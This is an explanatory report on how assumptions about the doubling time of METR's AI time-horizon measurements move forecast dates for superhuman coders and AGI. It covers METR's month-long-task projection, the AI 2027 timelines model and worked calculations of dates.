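# How doubling-time assumptions moved forecast dates for superhuman coders and AGI

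## Time horizons, doubling times and the arithmetic of a forecast date

Forecasts of advanced AI usually give the year by which AI will, with some probability, be able to do a certain kind of work. Since March 2025, several of the best-known forecasts have started from a trend measured by METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then works out the task length at which an AI's success rate drops to a stated level, usually 50% or 80%. That length, in human working time, is the AI's time horizon. It has grown by repeated doubling, and the calendar time one doubling takes is the doubling time. Forecasters get a date by extending the trend until the horizon reaches a chosen length, such as a month or ten years of work.

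METR used this arithmetic to project when AI could complete month-long tasks. The AI Futures Project, the research group behind the *AI 2027* scenario of April 2025, uses it with many additions. In every version, the date depends heavily on whether later doublings take as long as earlier ones.

### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure with 170 tasks. Sixty-six were single steps in a programmer's work that take a person 1 to 30 seconds, such as picking the shell script out of four file names. Another 97 came from HCAST, a collection of software, machine-learning, cybersecurity and reasoning tasks that take from a minute to about 30 hours. The last seven came from RE-Bench, a set of open-ended research-engineering problems of eight hours each. Writing a script to convert data from one format to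 another took people 56 minutes, and speeding up a tool for testing trading strategies by a factor of 30 took eight hours.

To get those lengths, METR timed people doing the tasks, in over 800 attempts that took 2,529 hours in total. For the longer tasks it used outside professionals, who had about five years of relevant experience on average and earned bonuses for finishing and for speed. A task's length is normally the geometric mean of the successful times, but the researchers had to estimate it for 21 tasks. AI agents then tried each task about eight times, and each try counted as a success or a failure.

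The next step turns those results into one number per AI. The researchers fit a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that gives the probability of success for a task of any length. Written as odds, it is

odds of success = (h / t)^β

where t is the human time for the task, h is the AI's 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h the odds are even, whatever β is. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model with the longest 80% horizon in the study, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15. That fourfold gap implies a β of about 1: cut the task to a quarter of the length and the odds rise to four to one, which is 80%.

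Finally, the researchers plotted each model's horizon on a logarithmic scale against its release date and fitted a straight line. The 50% horizon had doubled every 212 days since 2019, with a 95% confidence interval of 171 to 249 days, and the 80% horizon every 213 days. Choosing 80% instead of 50% therefore shifts the line by about two doublings but hardly changes its slope. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), the conference version of the paper, put the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes and kept the seven-month doubling time. When METR (2026) moved to a larger task suite in January 2026, the long-run doubling time was 196 days, both on the old tasks and on a mix of old and new ones.

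METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it posts its measurements, corrects several misreadings of the term "time horizon". A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the AI works; agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks of that length, and the odds on individual tasks vary. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, and on tasks near that length it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and was inconsistent on the rest. The human in the comparison is closer to a new hire or a freelancer than to someone who already knows the code. On a handful of real issues from METR's own software, Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the software's maintainers.

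Long time horizons are hard to measure because someone has to build very long tasks and pay people to do them. In May 2026 METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its task suite at the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in the full title of METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

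### What the dates are dates of

A horizon is not yet a milestone. The forecasts mostly concern four, which ask for progressively broader abilities with one exception.

The superhuman coder, or SC, was the main milestone of *AI 2027*. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) defines it as an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company does, much faster and more cheaply. Specifically, the company could use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human research engineers, and each agent would finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. An SC does not have to decide which experiments are worth coding.

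The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced the superhuman coder (SC) with the automated coder (AC) as its headline milestone. An AC can replace a company's entire coding staff, so the company would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AI. An AC working alone today would be as productive as the human coders working without AI. Unlike SC, AC does not require 30 times the speed or 30 times the numbers, so it is a weaker milestone and should arrive earlier. An SC date forecast in 2025 and an AC date forecast in 2026 therefore refer to different events.

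A superhuman AI researcher, or SAR, makes human AI researchers unnecessary. Besides coding, it needs what the forecasters call research taste, which is skill at choosing research directions, picking experiments and learning from the results. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes SAR as roughly the point where a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than have the world's best human researchers without AI. Top-expert-dominating AI, or TED-AI, matches or beats the best human experts in nearly every kind of mental work. An AI meets the model's test for TED-AI if it could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States, given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare. The AI Futures Project mostly avoids the term AGI because people define it so differently. When it does use the term, it refers loosely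 to this whole group of milestones.

Of the four milestones, only the coding ones are forecast directly from the time-horizon trend. In the December 2025 model, the steps after AC depend on research taste and on how much automating coding speeds up research. Doubling-time assumptions affect the SAR and TED-AI dates mainly by changing when coding is automated.

### Four inputs and a formula

To turn the trend into a date, a forecaster needs today's horizon, the horizon the milestone requires, today's doubling time D, and a per-doubling factor r, the length of each doubling divided by that of the one before. If r is 0.9, each doubling takes 10% less time than the last.

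Today's horizon and the target matter only through the number of doublings between them:

N = log₂(target horizon / current horizon)

When r is 1 the doubling time is constant, growth is exponential, and the time needed is simply N × D. Otherwise the doublings take D, then D × r, then D × r², and so on. That is a geometric series, and its sum is

time needed = D × (1 − r^N) / (1 − r)

Growth is superexponential when r is below 1 and subexponential when r is above 1. The pseudonymous physicist titotal points out in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models* that "superexponential" covers any curve that grows faster than an exponential, so a constant r below 1 is only one of infinitely many choices.

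If each doubling of the time horizon takes a fixed fraction r of the time the previous one took, and the first takes D, then N doublings take D(1 − r^N) / (1 − r). As N grows, r^N shrinks towards zero, so the total time can never exceed D / (1 − r). With r at 0.9, that limit is ten times the first doubling time. The horizon therefore passes every finite length by a fixed date. As titotal observes, one could start from a horizon of a nanosecond, require a horizon of a trillion years, and still get an arrival date before the limit. The AI Futures Project notes the same behaviour in the speedup AI gives to research: if each doubling took half as long as the last, infinitely many doublings would fit into twice the length of the first.

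Under subexponential growth, the horizon never becomes infinite at a finite date. If each doubling takes 1.1 times as long as the last (r = 1.1), the horizon grows as roughly the seventh power of time. That is fast at first, but any exponential eventually overtakes it.

Kwa and colleagues give the basic argument for an r below 1. An AI that could do everything human experts can do, at the stated success rate, would have an infinite horizon, so if such an AI ever arrives, the trend must at some point outrun an exponential. Growth in computing power and investment may also slow, which would lengthen successive doubling times and push r above 1. The record up to early 2025 gave little support to either view. METR tried fitting a straight line and a hyperbola (a curve that goes to infinity at a fixed date) to models released from 2019 to March 2025, and an exponential fit much better than both,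 though the trend could still bend later.

Doublings are also not all equally difficult. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) recomputed the horizons of 26 AIs on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, and found that it hardly rises between about two and 30 minutes. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for an AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are a factor of ten. A doubling time measured while models were moving through the easier range would be too short for the range after it, even if the underlying pace of progress never changed.

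AI that helps with AI research may speed up progress, which would also shorten the doublings, but Lifland and Jurkovic model this speedup separately and exclude it from r. The December 2025 model tracks the horizon against effective compute, meaning training compute adjusted for better algorithms, rather than calendar time. A 10% reduction per doubling in that model therefore does not translate directly into 10% less calendar time.

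Errors in the four inputs shift the forecast date by different amounts. If today's horizon is half the measured value, N rises by one and, at a constant pace, the date moves one doubling time later, whereas if D is twice the measured value, the wait doubles. Kwa and colleagues illustrate this with o1, an OpenAI model with a horizon of 39 minutes, about eight doublings short of a working month. At 218 days per doubling, the wait is 4.8 years. Halving the starting horizon adds 0.6 years, while doubling D adds another 4.8.

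METR knows how fast time horizons are growing more precisely than it knows how long they are. In a note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) put the usual error on a model's horizon at about a factor of two each way, and more for the newest models. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a plausible systematic error in the human times would move horizons by a factor of 2.3, or about 1.2 doublings. Doubling times moved by less than 10% in every version of that analysis. Changing the type of task shifts horizons more than either error. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for computer tasks that depend on vision, a gap of five to seven doublings.

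### A worked example

Lifland and Jurkovic's inputs for the AI 2027 model of April 2025 help show the effect of r. They started from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months as of March 2025. Where they let the pace change, each doubling took 10% less or 10% more time than the last. Jurkovic's central estimate of the horizon needed for a superhuman coder was 1.5 months, while Lifland's was ten years, in part because METR's test tasks are tidier than real work.

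The table uses targets of one month, which is close to Jurkovic's, and ten years. Lifland and Jurkovic count working time, at 40 hours a week and 2,000 hours a year, so a four-week month is 160 hours and ten years is 20,000 hours. Using METR's 167-hour month instead would change the result by about a week. Counting round the clock would add about two doublings to the ten-year target. All the dates were calculated for this report and are not outputs of the AI 2027 model.

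| Target (80% horizon) | Doublings from 15 minutes | r = 0.9 | r = 1 | r = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month (160 hours) | 9.3 | 28 months: July 2027 | 42 months: September 2028 | 64 months: July 2030 |
| Ten years (20,000 hours) | 16.3 | 37 months: April 2028 | 73 months: April 2031 | 168 months: early 2039 |

With r at 0.9 the limit is 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months, so the horizon passes every finite length by December 2028.

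A slowdown moves the forecast date more than an equal speedup because the changes compound. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the forecast date for the one-month target moves 14 months earlier. If each takes 10% more, it moves 22 months later. For the ten-year target, the shifts are 36 and 94 months. By the seventeenth doubling, when the horizon reaches ten years, the original doubling time of 4.5 months has shrunk to about 25 days with the speedup or grown to almost 21 months with the slowdown. The time saved is limited because no doubling can take less than zero time, whereas the delay can grow indefinitely.

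The choice of target, on the other hand, matters much less if doubling times shrink. The two targets differ by a factor of 125, and a forecaster could reasonably hold either. Choosing the higher one delays the forecast date by 31 months if the doubling time is constant, 103 months if r is 1.1, and about nine months if r is 0.9. A forecaster who assumes shrinking doubling times therefore need not worry much about what horizon a superhuman coder requires, for which Lifland's 80% range ran from one month to 1,200 years. But the forecast then depends heavily on r, for which there is far less data than for D.

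D is also uncertain, and Lifland and Jurkovic gave it an 80% range of 2.5 to 9 months. At r = 1, that range puts the one-month target anywhere from February 2027 to March 2032, a wider spread than across the whole top row of the table. For the ten-year target, the same range of D spans about 106 months, less than the roughly 131 months spanned by the three values of r. The comparison is rough because nobody offered 0.9 and 1.1 as the ends of an 80% range, but it fits the algebra. D multiplies the total at any distance, while r compounds, so r matters more for more distant targets.

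The calculation behind these dates is also simpler than that of any published forecast. Lifland and Jurkovic added about four months for making the AI cheap and fast enough to count as a superhuman coder, subtracted about one month because companies have better models in-house than they release, and then applied the research speedup, which makes the forecast date earlier.

### Medians and most likely years

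Because all these inputs are uncertain, forecasters draw each one at random from a range, compute a date, and repeat this thousands of times. Two summaries of the resulting dates are very common. The median date is the one by which half of the runs have reached the milestone, so the forecaster gives a 50% chance of arrival by then. The modal year is the year in which the most runs reach it.

In this kind of forecast, the mode is usually earlier than the median, because slow draws can push dates out much further than fast draws can pull them in, which leaves a long late tail. Lifland's April 2025 version of the time-horizon model had a modal year of 2026 and a median of August 2027. Its 80% range ran from October 2025, less than two years before the median, to 2039, more than eleven years after it. Anyone who compares one forecaster's modal year with another's median may therefore see a disagreement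 of a year or more even if the two forecasts are the same.

A small change in a forecaster's probabilities can also move the median by years. Lifland gave a 45% chance to shrinking doubling times, 45% to constant ones and 10% to lengthening ones. Applying those weights to the ten-year row of the table, with everything else fixed, gives a 45% chance of arrival by April 2028 and a median of April 2031. Shifting six percentage points from constant to shrinking doubling times raises the chance of arrival by April 2028 to 51%, which moves the median three years earlier. In a real simulation, D and the target also vary, so the median changes more gradually.

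## METR's projection of month-long tasks

METR published the simplest forecast based on the trend in March 2025, in the paper that introduced the time horizon. Kwa and colleagues assumed a constant doubling time and extended the trend until the 50% horizon reached one month. Their central estimate for that date was late 2029, with an 80% interval from late 2028 to early 2031. The calculation does not account for AI speeding up research or for differences between test tasks and real jobs.

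A month here means 167 working hours, since people cannot work around the clock. Kwa and colleagues chose this length for two reasons. First, Richard Ngo had proposed rating an AI by the longest working time over which it still outperforms most experts, and argued that an AI that did so at one month would exceed people at writing large applications, founding startups and making scientific discoveries. Second, a new employee starts to be useful after roughly a month, so an AI with a one-month horizon might be able to learn a company's context the way a new hire does.

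METR's forecast is narrower than Ngo's idea because it covers only software and research tasks. It is also based on a success rate of only 50%. Requiring 80% success would add about two doublings, or 14 months at METR's rate of one doubling every seven months.

### The models behind the line

METR fitted the line to 13 models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025. GPT-2 cannot take in enough text at once to run METR's agent software, so the researchers gave it zero on every task longer than a minute because the far more capable GPT-3 scored zero on them. Removing these assumed zeros made almost no difference. OpenAI no longer offered the original GPT-3, so METR tested a close substitute and plotted it at GPT-3's release date.

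METR's first exploratory data covered nine models from 2023 and 2024, tested only on the longer tasks, and gave a doubling time of about six months. But only two of the nine came from 2023, and the error bars were very wide. The 2024 models alone gave a doubling time of about three months. The researchers concluded that no extrapolation from so little data would be robust, so they wrote the 66 very short tasks to measure older models and extend the trend back to 2019.

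The doubling time was 212 days over the longer record and 191 days for models since 2023 on the longer tasks. The similarity is decent evidence that the very short tasks did not distort the slope. Still, the central date fell in late 2029 because METR fit the trend to six years of models instead of one.

### How METR built the date range

For each source of error, Kwa and colleagues randomly altered the data 10,000 times and looked at how the projected date changed. They redrew the samples of tasks, runs and models. They also tried ten combinations of settings for weighting the tasks and fitting the success curves, and multiplied every task's human time by a random factor based on how much the times of METR's human testers varied. Then they combined all of these into one distribution of dates.

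Resampling the tasks and runs accounted for most of the spread. Very few of the altered datasets gave a doubling time much longer than eight months, so the 80% interval is only about two years wide. Errors in individual horizons have a limited effect on the slope because they tend to affect all the models in the same way. If the test tasks are unusually hard for AI, every model's horizon comes out too short, and the trend line moves down without changing its slope much.

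Each straight line in this exercise assumes a constant doubling time. The interval reflects how well METR knew the past doubling time and leaves out the possibility that it will change. Kwa and colleagues said most of their uncertainty came from future changes in the trend and doubts about real-world tasks, neither of which is in the interval.

A rough calculation, which is not METR's, gives a sense of how much the first omission matters. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 59 minutes in late February 2025, 7.4 doublings short of a month. At a constant 212 days per doubling, the horizon reaches a month in June 2029. That is a few months before METR's central date because Claude 3.7 Sonnet lay above the fitted line. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, the date is April 2028, before METR's interval begins. If each takes 10% more, it is February 2031, around where the interval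 ends. These modest changes in pace produce dates 34 months apart, a wider range than METR's whole interval.

METR named three things that might change the pace. Since 2024, AI companies had been training models specifically to carry out long sequences of actions, by rewarding them for successful outcomes. This might keep working or be a one-time gain, but METR thought it more likely than not to speed up the trend. METR expected limits on computing power to slow the trend somewhat. It also thought AI would probably automate a substantial part of AI research once horizons reached tens of hours, which would shorten the time needed to get from there to a month.

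It is harder to estimate how many months the doubts about real-world tasks would shift the projection. All of METR's tasks are scored automatically, none involves working with or against other agents, and very few penalize a single mistake heavily. To see whether this mattered, the researchers rated the longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as unclear feedback or a changing environment. The average task scored 3.2 and none scored above 8, whereas writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

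AI agents did worse on messier tasks than task length alone would predict, with success rates about eight percentage points lower for each additional point of messiness. But they improved just as quickly on messier tasks. On tasks of under an hour, success rates rose by about 40 percentage points in both the messier and the tidier half. This supports applying the same rate of improvement to work somewhat messier than METR tested. It is little evidence about work as messy as a research paper, since METR had no such tasks.

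### The faster trend since 2024

The last few models in the March 2025 data lay above the trend line fitted to six years of data. A fit to the 2024 models alone gave a doubling time of 104 days, about half the long-run figure. Kwa and colleagues wrote in the post accompanying the paper that fitting only the 2024 and 2025 data would bring the projected date for month-long tasks forward by about 2.5 years. With that fit, the paper put a 50% probability on month-long tasks arriving in 2027 or early 2028.

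METR did not adopt the faster trend as its forecast. The trend rested on only six models, and the researchers could not rule out that the acceleration was noise. Their one outside comparison was SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of fixes to real open-source software, which gave a doubling time of only about 70 days. But the benchmark's human completion times assume an engineer who has already spent a few hours getting to know the code. Leaving out those hours understates the work on short tasks by a larger proportion than on long ones, so weak models' horizons come out too short and the trend too steep.

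The post also tested what would happen if every horizon measurement were off by a factor of ten. The arrival date would change by only about two years, because a factor of ten is 3.3 doublings of 212 days each. A twofold change in the doubling time moved the date further, by 2.5 years. On the faster trend, the same tenfold error would move the date by less than a year. Critics who objected that METR's tasks were too easy, or its human testers too slow, raised a real problem with the measure, but only a very large error of that kind would move the date as far as the choice between two trends that METR had already measured.

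The conference version of the paper left open which doubling time to use. With OpenAI's o3 included, Kwa and colleagues found a long-run doubling time of 207 days, with an interval of 166 to 240, and widened the projected range for month-long tasks to between mid-2028 and mid-2031. They also found that o3 was further above the long-run trend than chance would easily explain (p = 0.006), which strengthened the case that progress had sped up. But the estimated speedup was smaller, because the doubling time for 2024 models rose from 104 days to 143. Over 7.4 doublings, that 39-day difference adds more than nine months.

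### Time Horizon 1.1

By the end of 2025, the best models could do most of METR's tasks, which left few that could distinguish one strong model from another. In January 2026, METR released a revised measurement, Time Horizon 1.1, with 228 tasks instead of 170. It added 73 tasks, removed 15, and changed the definition or human completion time of 53 others. Most of the tasks it removed or changed had confusing instructions, faulty scoring, or loopholes AIs could exploit. METR also moved its tests to different software, which had a fairly small effect on the results.

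The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, which made estimates at the top of the range more precise. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the confidence interval fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate. But METR had timed people on only five of those 31 tasks and estimated the times for the rest.

The table shows METR's doubling times in days, by publication and by how far back the fit goes. The 191-day figure excludes the very short tasks. METR did not retest pre-2023 models on the new tasks, so the long-run figure in the last row combines those models' old scores with new scores for later models.

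| Publication | Since 2019 | Since 2023 | From 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 paper | 212 | 191 | 104 |
| Conference version | 207 | – | 143 |
| January 2026, old tasks | 196 | 165 | 109 |
| January 2026, new tasks | 196 | 131 | 89 |

The long-run doubling time hardly changed, but the doubling time since 2023 fell by about a fifth, because the new tasks lowered the older models' horizons and raised the newer ones'. The horizons of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55% and Claude Opus 4.5's rose by 11%. METR says this is probably because the new tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulty and so measure a slightly different trend. It considers the new set better overall.

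Horizons may also have grown faster since 2023 partly because the models started with short ones. On the new tasks, both versions of GPT-4 had horizons of about three and a half minutes. Horizons doubled about six and a half times from there to Claude Opus 4.5, and about three of those doublings were below 30 minutes, in the range that Fithian found to be easy.

METR did not publish a new projection for month-long tasks with the revision, but one can be calculated. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of 320 minutes on the new tasks, five doublings short of the 167 hours in a month-long task. METR's long-run doubling time gives a date of July 2028. The new doubling time since 2023 gives September 2027, and the one since 2024 gives February 2027. The choice of how many years to fit therefore moves the date by about 17 months.

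Changing the tasks also moved the projected date. The doubling time since 2023 was 165 days on the old tasks and 131 days on the new ones. Keeping the old figure would put the date in February 2028, more than five months later than the new figure does. The same revision raised Claude Opus 4.5's horizon from 289 to 320 minutes, which moves the date by less than a month. Even when METR replaces or rewrites tasks mainly to measure horizons better, most of the effect on the date comes from the change in doubling time.

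### A benchmark running out of room

The new tasks did not stay useful for long either. In March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) revisited Cotra's January forecast of how long time horizons would be at the end of the year. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours. Cotra, who had since joined METR, had guessed 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 and a 20% chance of more than about 40. METR then estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released two and a half months after Opus 4.5. Cotra concluded that the January forecast was much too conservative.

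Cotra did not take the 12-hour estimate literally. Its 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because so few tasks were still hard enough to be informative. That range spans more than three and a half doublings, so it fits almost any slope between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. In March METR also corrected a mistake in how it fitted the success curves. Its measurements were unreliable above 16 hours, and the one-month target was about ten times that long.

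### The November 2026 results

In METR's next update, on 20 November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The new tasks include some that are much longer than the old ones and some that are more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article.

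The table gives a rough check of the two slopes twenty months after the original paper. It starts from a horizon of one hour in March 2025 and calculates the horizon each constant doubling time predicts for November 2026. It then starts from 27 hours in November 2026, which is 2.6 doublings short of a 167-hour month, and calculates when the horizon would reach 167 hours. These calculations are this report's own, not a METR forecast.

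| Doubling time | Predicted horizon, November 2026 | One month, starting from 27 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 7 hours | mid-2028 |
| 4 months | 32 hours | October 2027 |
| 3.6 months | 47 hours | September 2027 |

The seven-month trend predicted 7 hours, but models reached 27, almost four times as long. On that trend, they would have reached 27 hours about 13 months later than they did. Growth from one hour to 27 meant doubling every 4.2 months, much closer to the faster trend that METR had declined to rely on. All of this growth was also above the two-to-30-minute range that Fithian found to be easy.

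Even if the doubling time returned to seven months from now on, the horizon would reach month-long tasks in mid-2028, before METR's original interval began and roughly a year and a half before its central estimate. That part of the change comes from progress that has already happened. If the doubling time stayed at 3.6 months, the date would be another nine months earlier, in September 2027, within the period that held half the probability under the 2024–2025 trend.

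A serious caveat is that the one-hour and 27-hour figures come from different sets of tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 5.3 hours on the January tasks. Reaching 27 hours a year later takes only 2.3 doublings, or one every five months, which does not fit well with METR's 3.6 months. Growth may have slowed during 2026. But it seems at least as likely that the new tasks are harder for AI than old ones of the same length, which would shorten the measured horizon and make 27 hours an understatement of the progress since March 2025. Combining measurements from the two task sets cannot show which explanation is right.

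A mismatch in the level of the time horizon has a fairly small effect on the projected date. At 3.6 months per doubling, even a tenfold difference shifts the date by only about a year.

METR's estimates look more like a single step to a faster pace around 2024 than a steady shortening of doubling times. The November figure of 3.6 months is about half the seven-month doubling time of the six-year trend. But at about 110 days, it is almost the same as the 109 days estimated from the old tasks for models since 2024, and longer than the 89 days from the January revision. If doublings had taken 104 days in March 2025 and each had then been 10% shorter than the last, they would now take about 45 days. However, the tasks changed twice in a year, which could easily hide a small trend in either direction.

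Kinniment and colleagues also found that models did less well on work that is hard to score. The models usually matched or beat skilled people on coding and optimisation tasks, and they were improving on the harder-to-score tasks too. But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful, as Newsroom America reports, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A 167-hour horizon on checkable tasks in September 2027 would therefore not mean that AI could do every month-long task in a researcher's job.

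Horizons are now in the tens of hours, the range at which Kwa and colleagues expected AI to start speeding up further progress by automating research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined this directly at one company. But a gradual change in the doubling time would now have little effect on the date for month-long tasks. If the remaining 2.6 doublings started at 3.6 months and each took 10% less time than the one before, the date would be about three weeks earlier than with a constant doubling time. If each took 10% more, it would be about three and a half weeks later. In March 2025, with 7.4 doublings to go, the same 10% changes gave dates almost three years apart.

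## The AI 2027 model of April 2025

METR's projection kept the doubling time constant and stopped at a horizon of one month. The forecast that accompanied the *AI 2027* scenario a few weeks later let doublings get shorter or longer and extended beyond one month. In it, Lifland and Jurkovic forecast when the leading AI company would have a superhuman coder (SC) in-house. In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP, Lifland explained that they started with coding because it is a step towards automating AI research. They thought AGI might follow within months or a year of full coding automation. Their dates assume no large catastrophe, no government or voluntary slowdown, and no serious disruption to supply chains.

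AI 2027 uses two models to forecast when superhuman coders will arrive. The time-horizon-extension model extrapolates METR's trend until it reaches a superhuman coder. The benchmarks-and-gaps model uses the trend for only part of the forecast and estimates the rest separately. Assumptions about doubling times therefore affect the time-horizon-extension model far more.

### From 15 minutes to a superhuman coder

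The time-horizon-extension model starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon of 15 minutes, which Lifland and Jurkovic entered without a range. Unlike METR, they also required the AI to finish a task at least as quickly and cheaply as a person would. This leaves the starting value unchanged because running the AIs cost METR less than people would have cost.

Lifland chose an 80% success rate as a compromise. An AI with skills as well-rounded as a programming team's would need a success rate somewhat below 50% to replace the team, partly because METR's task times include only the people who succeeded. Current AIs have much more uneven skills, so Lifland thought they might need 90% or more. He expected a superhuman coder to be more well-rounded than current AIs and settled on 80%, a level METR already reported.

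The forecasters weighed METR's long-run doubling time of seven months against two shorter recent ones, 3.5 months on METR's tasks since 2024 and 2.5 months on SWE-bench Verified. They chose about 4.5 months, with an 80% interval of 2.5 to 9 months. They had therefore adopted a faster pace than the one behind METR's central estimate before making any assumption about the shape of growth.

The two forecasters disagreed most about the horizon an SC needs. Lifland first guessed six months, with an 80% interval from one week to 12 years, for real work at an AI company, timed on the best programmers with strong incentives. Lifland then raised this to ten years on METR's scale, partly because real projects often lack the clear feedback that METR's tasks provide. METR's human testers were also competent but not the best in the world, often not specialists, and new to the code. Slower testers make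 a task count as longer, so an AI needs a longer measured horizon to match a top engineer. Some of METR's scoring is harsher than real life, which favored a shorter horizon.

Jurkovic estimated a horizon of 1.5 months, with an 80% interval from 16 hours to two working years. METR's human testers would score a horizon of only about 90 minutes, so an AI might outperform people at many coding tasks long before its horizon reached years. Jurkovic treated ten years, Lifland's central value, as a sensible upper bound.

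Lifland and Jurkovic then made two adjustments. The first added time because an AI that has just reached the required horizon may not yet be as fast and cheap as an SC has to be. Lifland used the rate at which AI prices had been falling to estimate that closing this gap would take about seven months, starting from human cost and speed. But the AIs in METR's tests were already perhaps 5 to 10 times cheaper than people on average, and about five times faster, so Lifland and Jurkovic cut the estimate to four months, with an 80% interval of half a month to 30 months. The second adjustment subtracted 1.2 months for the lead of companies' in-house models, with an interval of one week to six months.

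### The three growth shapes

Each run of the simulation is assigned one growth shape, which stays fixed throughout. Lifland's weights for exponential, superexponential and subexponential growth were 45%, 45% and 10%, and Jurkovic's were 50%, 40% and 10%. In every superexponential or subexponential run, the doubling time changes by 10% with each doubling, so the simulation does not vary how fast doublings shrink.

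The forecasters took superexponential growth seriously for two reasons. First, METR's trend seemed to have sped up since 2024, though on few data points. Second, for people, the step from one-month to two-month tasks seems smaller than the step from one-day to two-day tasks, because someone who can plan and run a month-long project already has most of the skills for a longer one. They were unsure whether this carries over to AI, which had so far relied more on knowledge than on general reasoning. Subexponential growth would make sense if each longer horizon required a lot of training on tasks of that length.

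The weights are rough. Lifland told AXRP that the trend seemed likely to be superexponential, but there was little empirical support for this and a number of other people disagreed, so the two main shapes got similar weight. The 10% was also a quick choice. The AI Futures Project wrote in its December 2025 *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* that it had not spent much time considering different functions and had used a simple one.

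### The research speedup

Even the "exponential" runs speed up in calendar time. Lifland and Jurkovic measured progress in months at the 2024 pace, a unit that works like effective compute. In an exponential run, every doubling takes the same number of these months, but the calendar time it takes depends on how fast AI research is going. Lifland told AXRP that slower growth in investment, chip production and research staff would lengthen the calendar time, while AI that does AI research would shorten it.

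The model represents AI's help with research as a multiplier on algorithmic progress. The multiplier starts at about 1.1, based on Jurkovic's guess that chatbots and coding assistants had made algorithms improve 3% to 30% faster. When the superhuman coder arrives, the multiplier is 8.5 in Lifland's version (80% interval 2.5 to 40) and 5.5 in Jurkovic's (2 to 20). Between those points, it grows by a constant percentage for each unit of progress, so Lifland's multiplier is 3.06 at the halfway point. This is higher than Lifland intended because of a coding error, which the team later corrected.

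Only half of AI progress speeds up this way, because Lifland and Jurkovic attributed the other half to growth in computing power. The overall pace is therefore the average of the multiplier and one. With Lifland's numbers, AI progress runs at about twice the 2024 pace halfway to SC and nearly five times that pace when SC arrives.

The research speedup makes doublings progressively shorter even in the exponential runs. At Lifland's median values, the first doubling takes about 4.5 calendar months and the last takes just over one. Over 16 doublings, each takes on average about 8% less time than the one before, so the speedup alone bends the curve almost as much as the 10% rule would. The superexponential runs combine both effects, so each doubling takes on average about 17% less time than the one before, and the last takes about six days. For this reason, titotal objected that the label "exponential"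 was misleading, and the forecasters added a note that the label applies before AI starts automating research.

### Two branches, 20 months apart

With every input set to Lifland's median and only the growth shape changed, the superhuman coder arrives in January 2027 if growth is superexponential, meaning each doubling takes less time than the last, and in September 2028 if growth is exponential. The AI Futures Project also gives a range of 2027 to 2028 for this model at median parameters.

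The table repeats the calculation using the published medians, in months. The first row uses 4.7 months because the simulation draws the doubling time from a lognormal distribution whose median is the geometric mean of 2.5 and 9.

| Step | Superexponential | Exponential |
|---|---|---|
| 16.3 doublings, the first taking 4.7 months | 39 | 77 |
| Adding 4 months for cost and speed | 43 | 81 |
| After the research speedup | 22 | 42 |
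| Subtracting the lead of internal models | 21 | 41 |
| Date, counting from April 2025 | January 2027 | September 2028 |

Without the research speedup or other adjustments, the formula gave April 2028 if doubling times shrink (the superexponential branch) and April 2031 if they stay constant (the exponential branch). The research speedup accounts for almost all of the difference between these dates and the full model's. It cuts the time needed nearly in half, saving 20 months in the superexponential branch and 39 in the exponential one.

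The speedup also makes the growth shape matter less. The two branches are 38 months apart at the 2024 pace but only 20 months apart on the calendar, because the speedup roughly halves both waits. The choice of shape would therefore matter more to a forecaster who expected little help from AI in research. The same steps put the subexponential branch in early 2033, or later if growth in computing power slows first.

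The choice between exponential and superexponential growth changes Jurkovic's dates less. Going from a horizon of 15 minutes to one of 1.5 months takes ten doublings instead of 16, so a 10% change compounds over fewer doublings. At Jurkovic's medians, SC arrives in November 2026 with superexponential growth and ten months later, in September 2027, with exponential growth.

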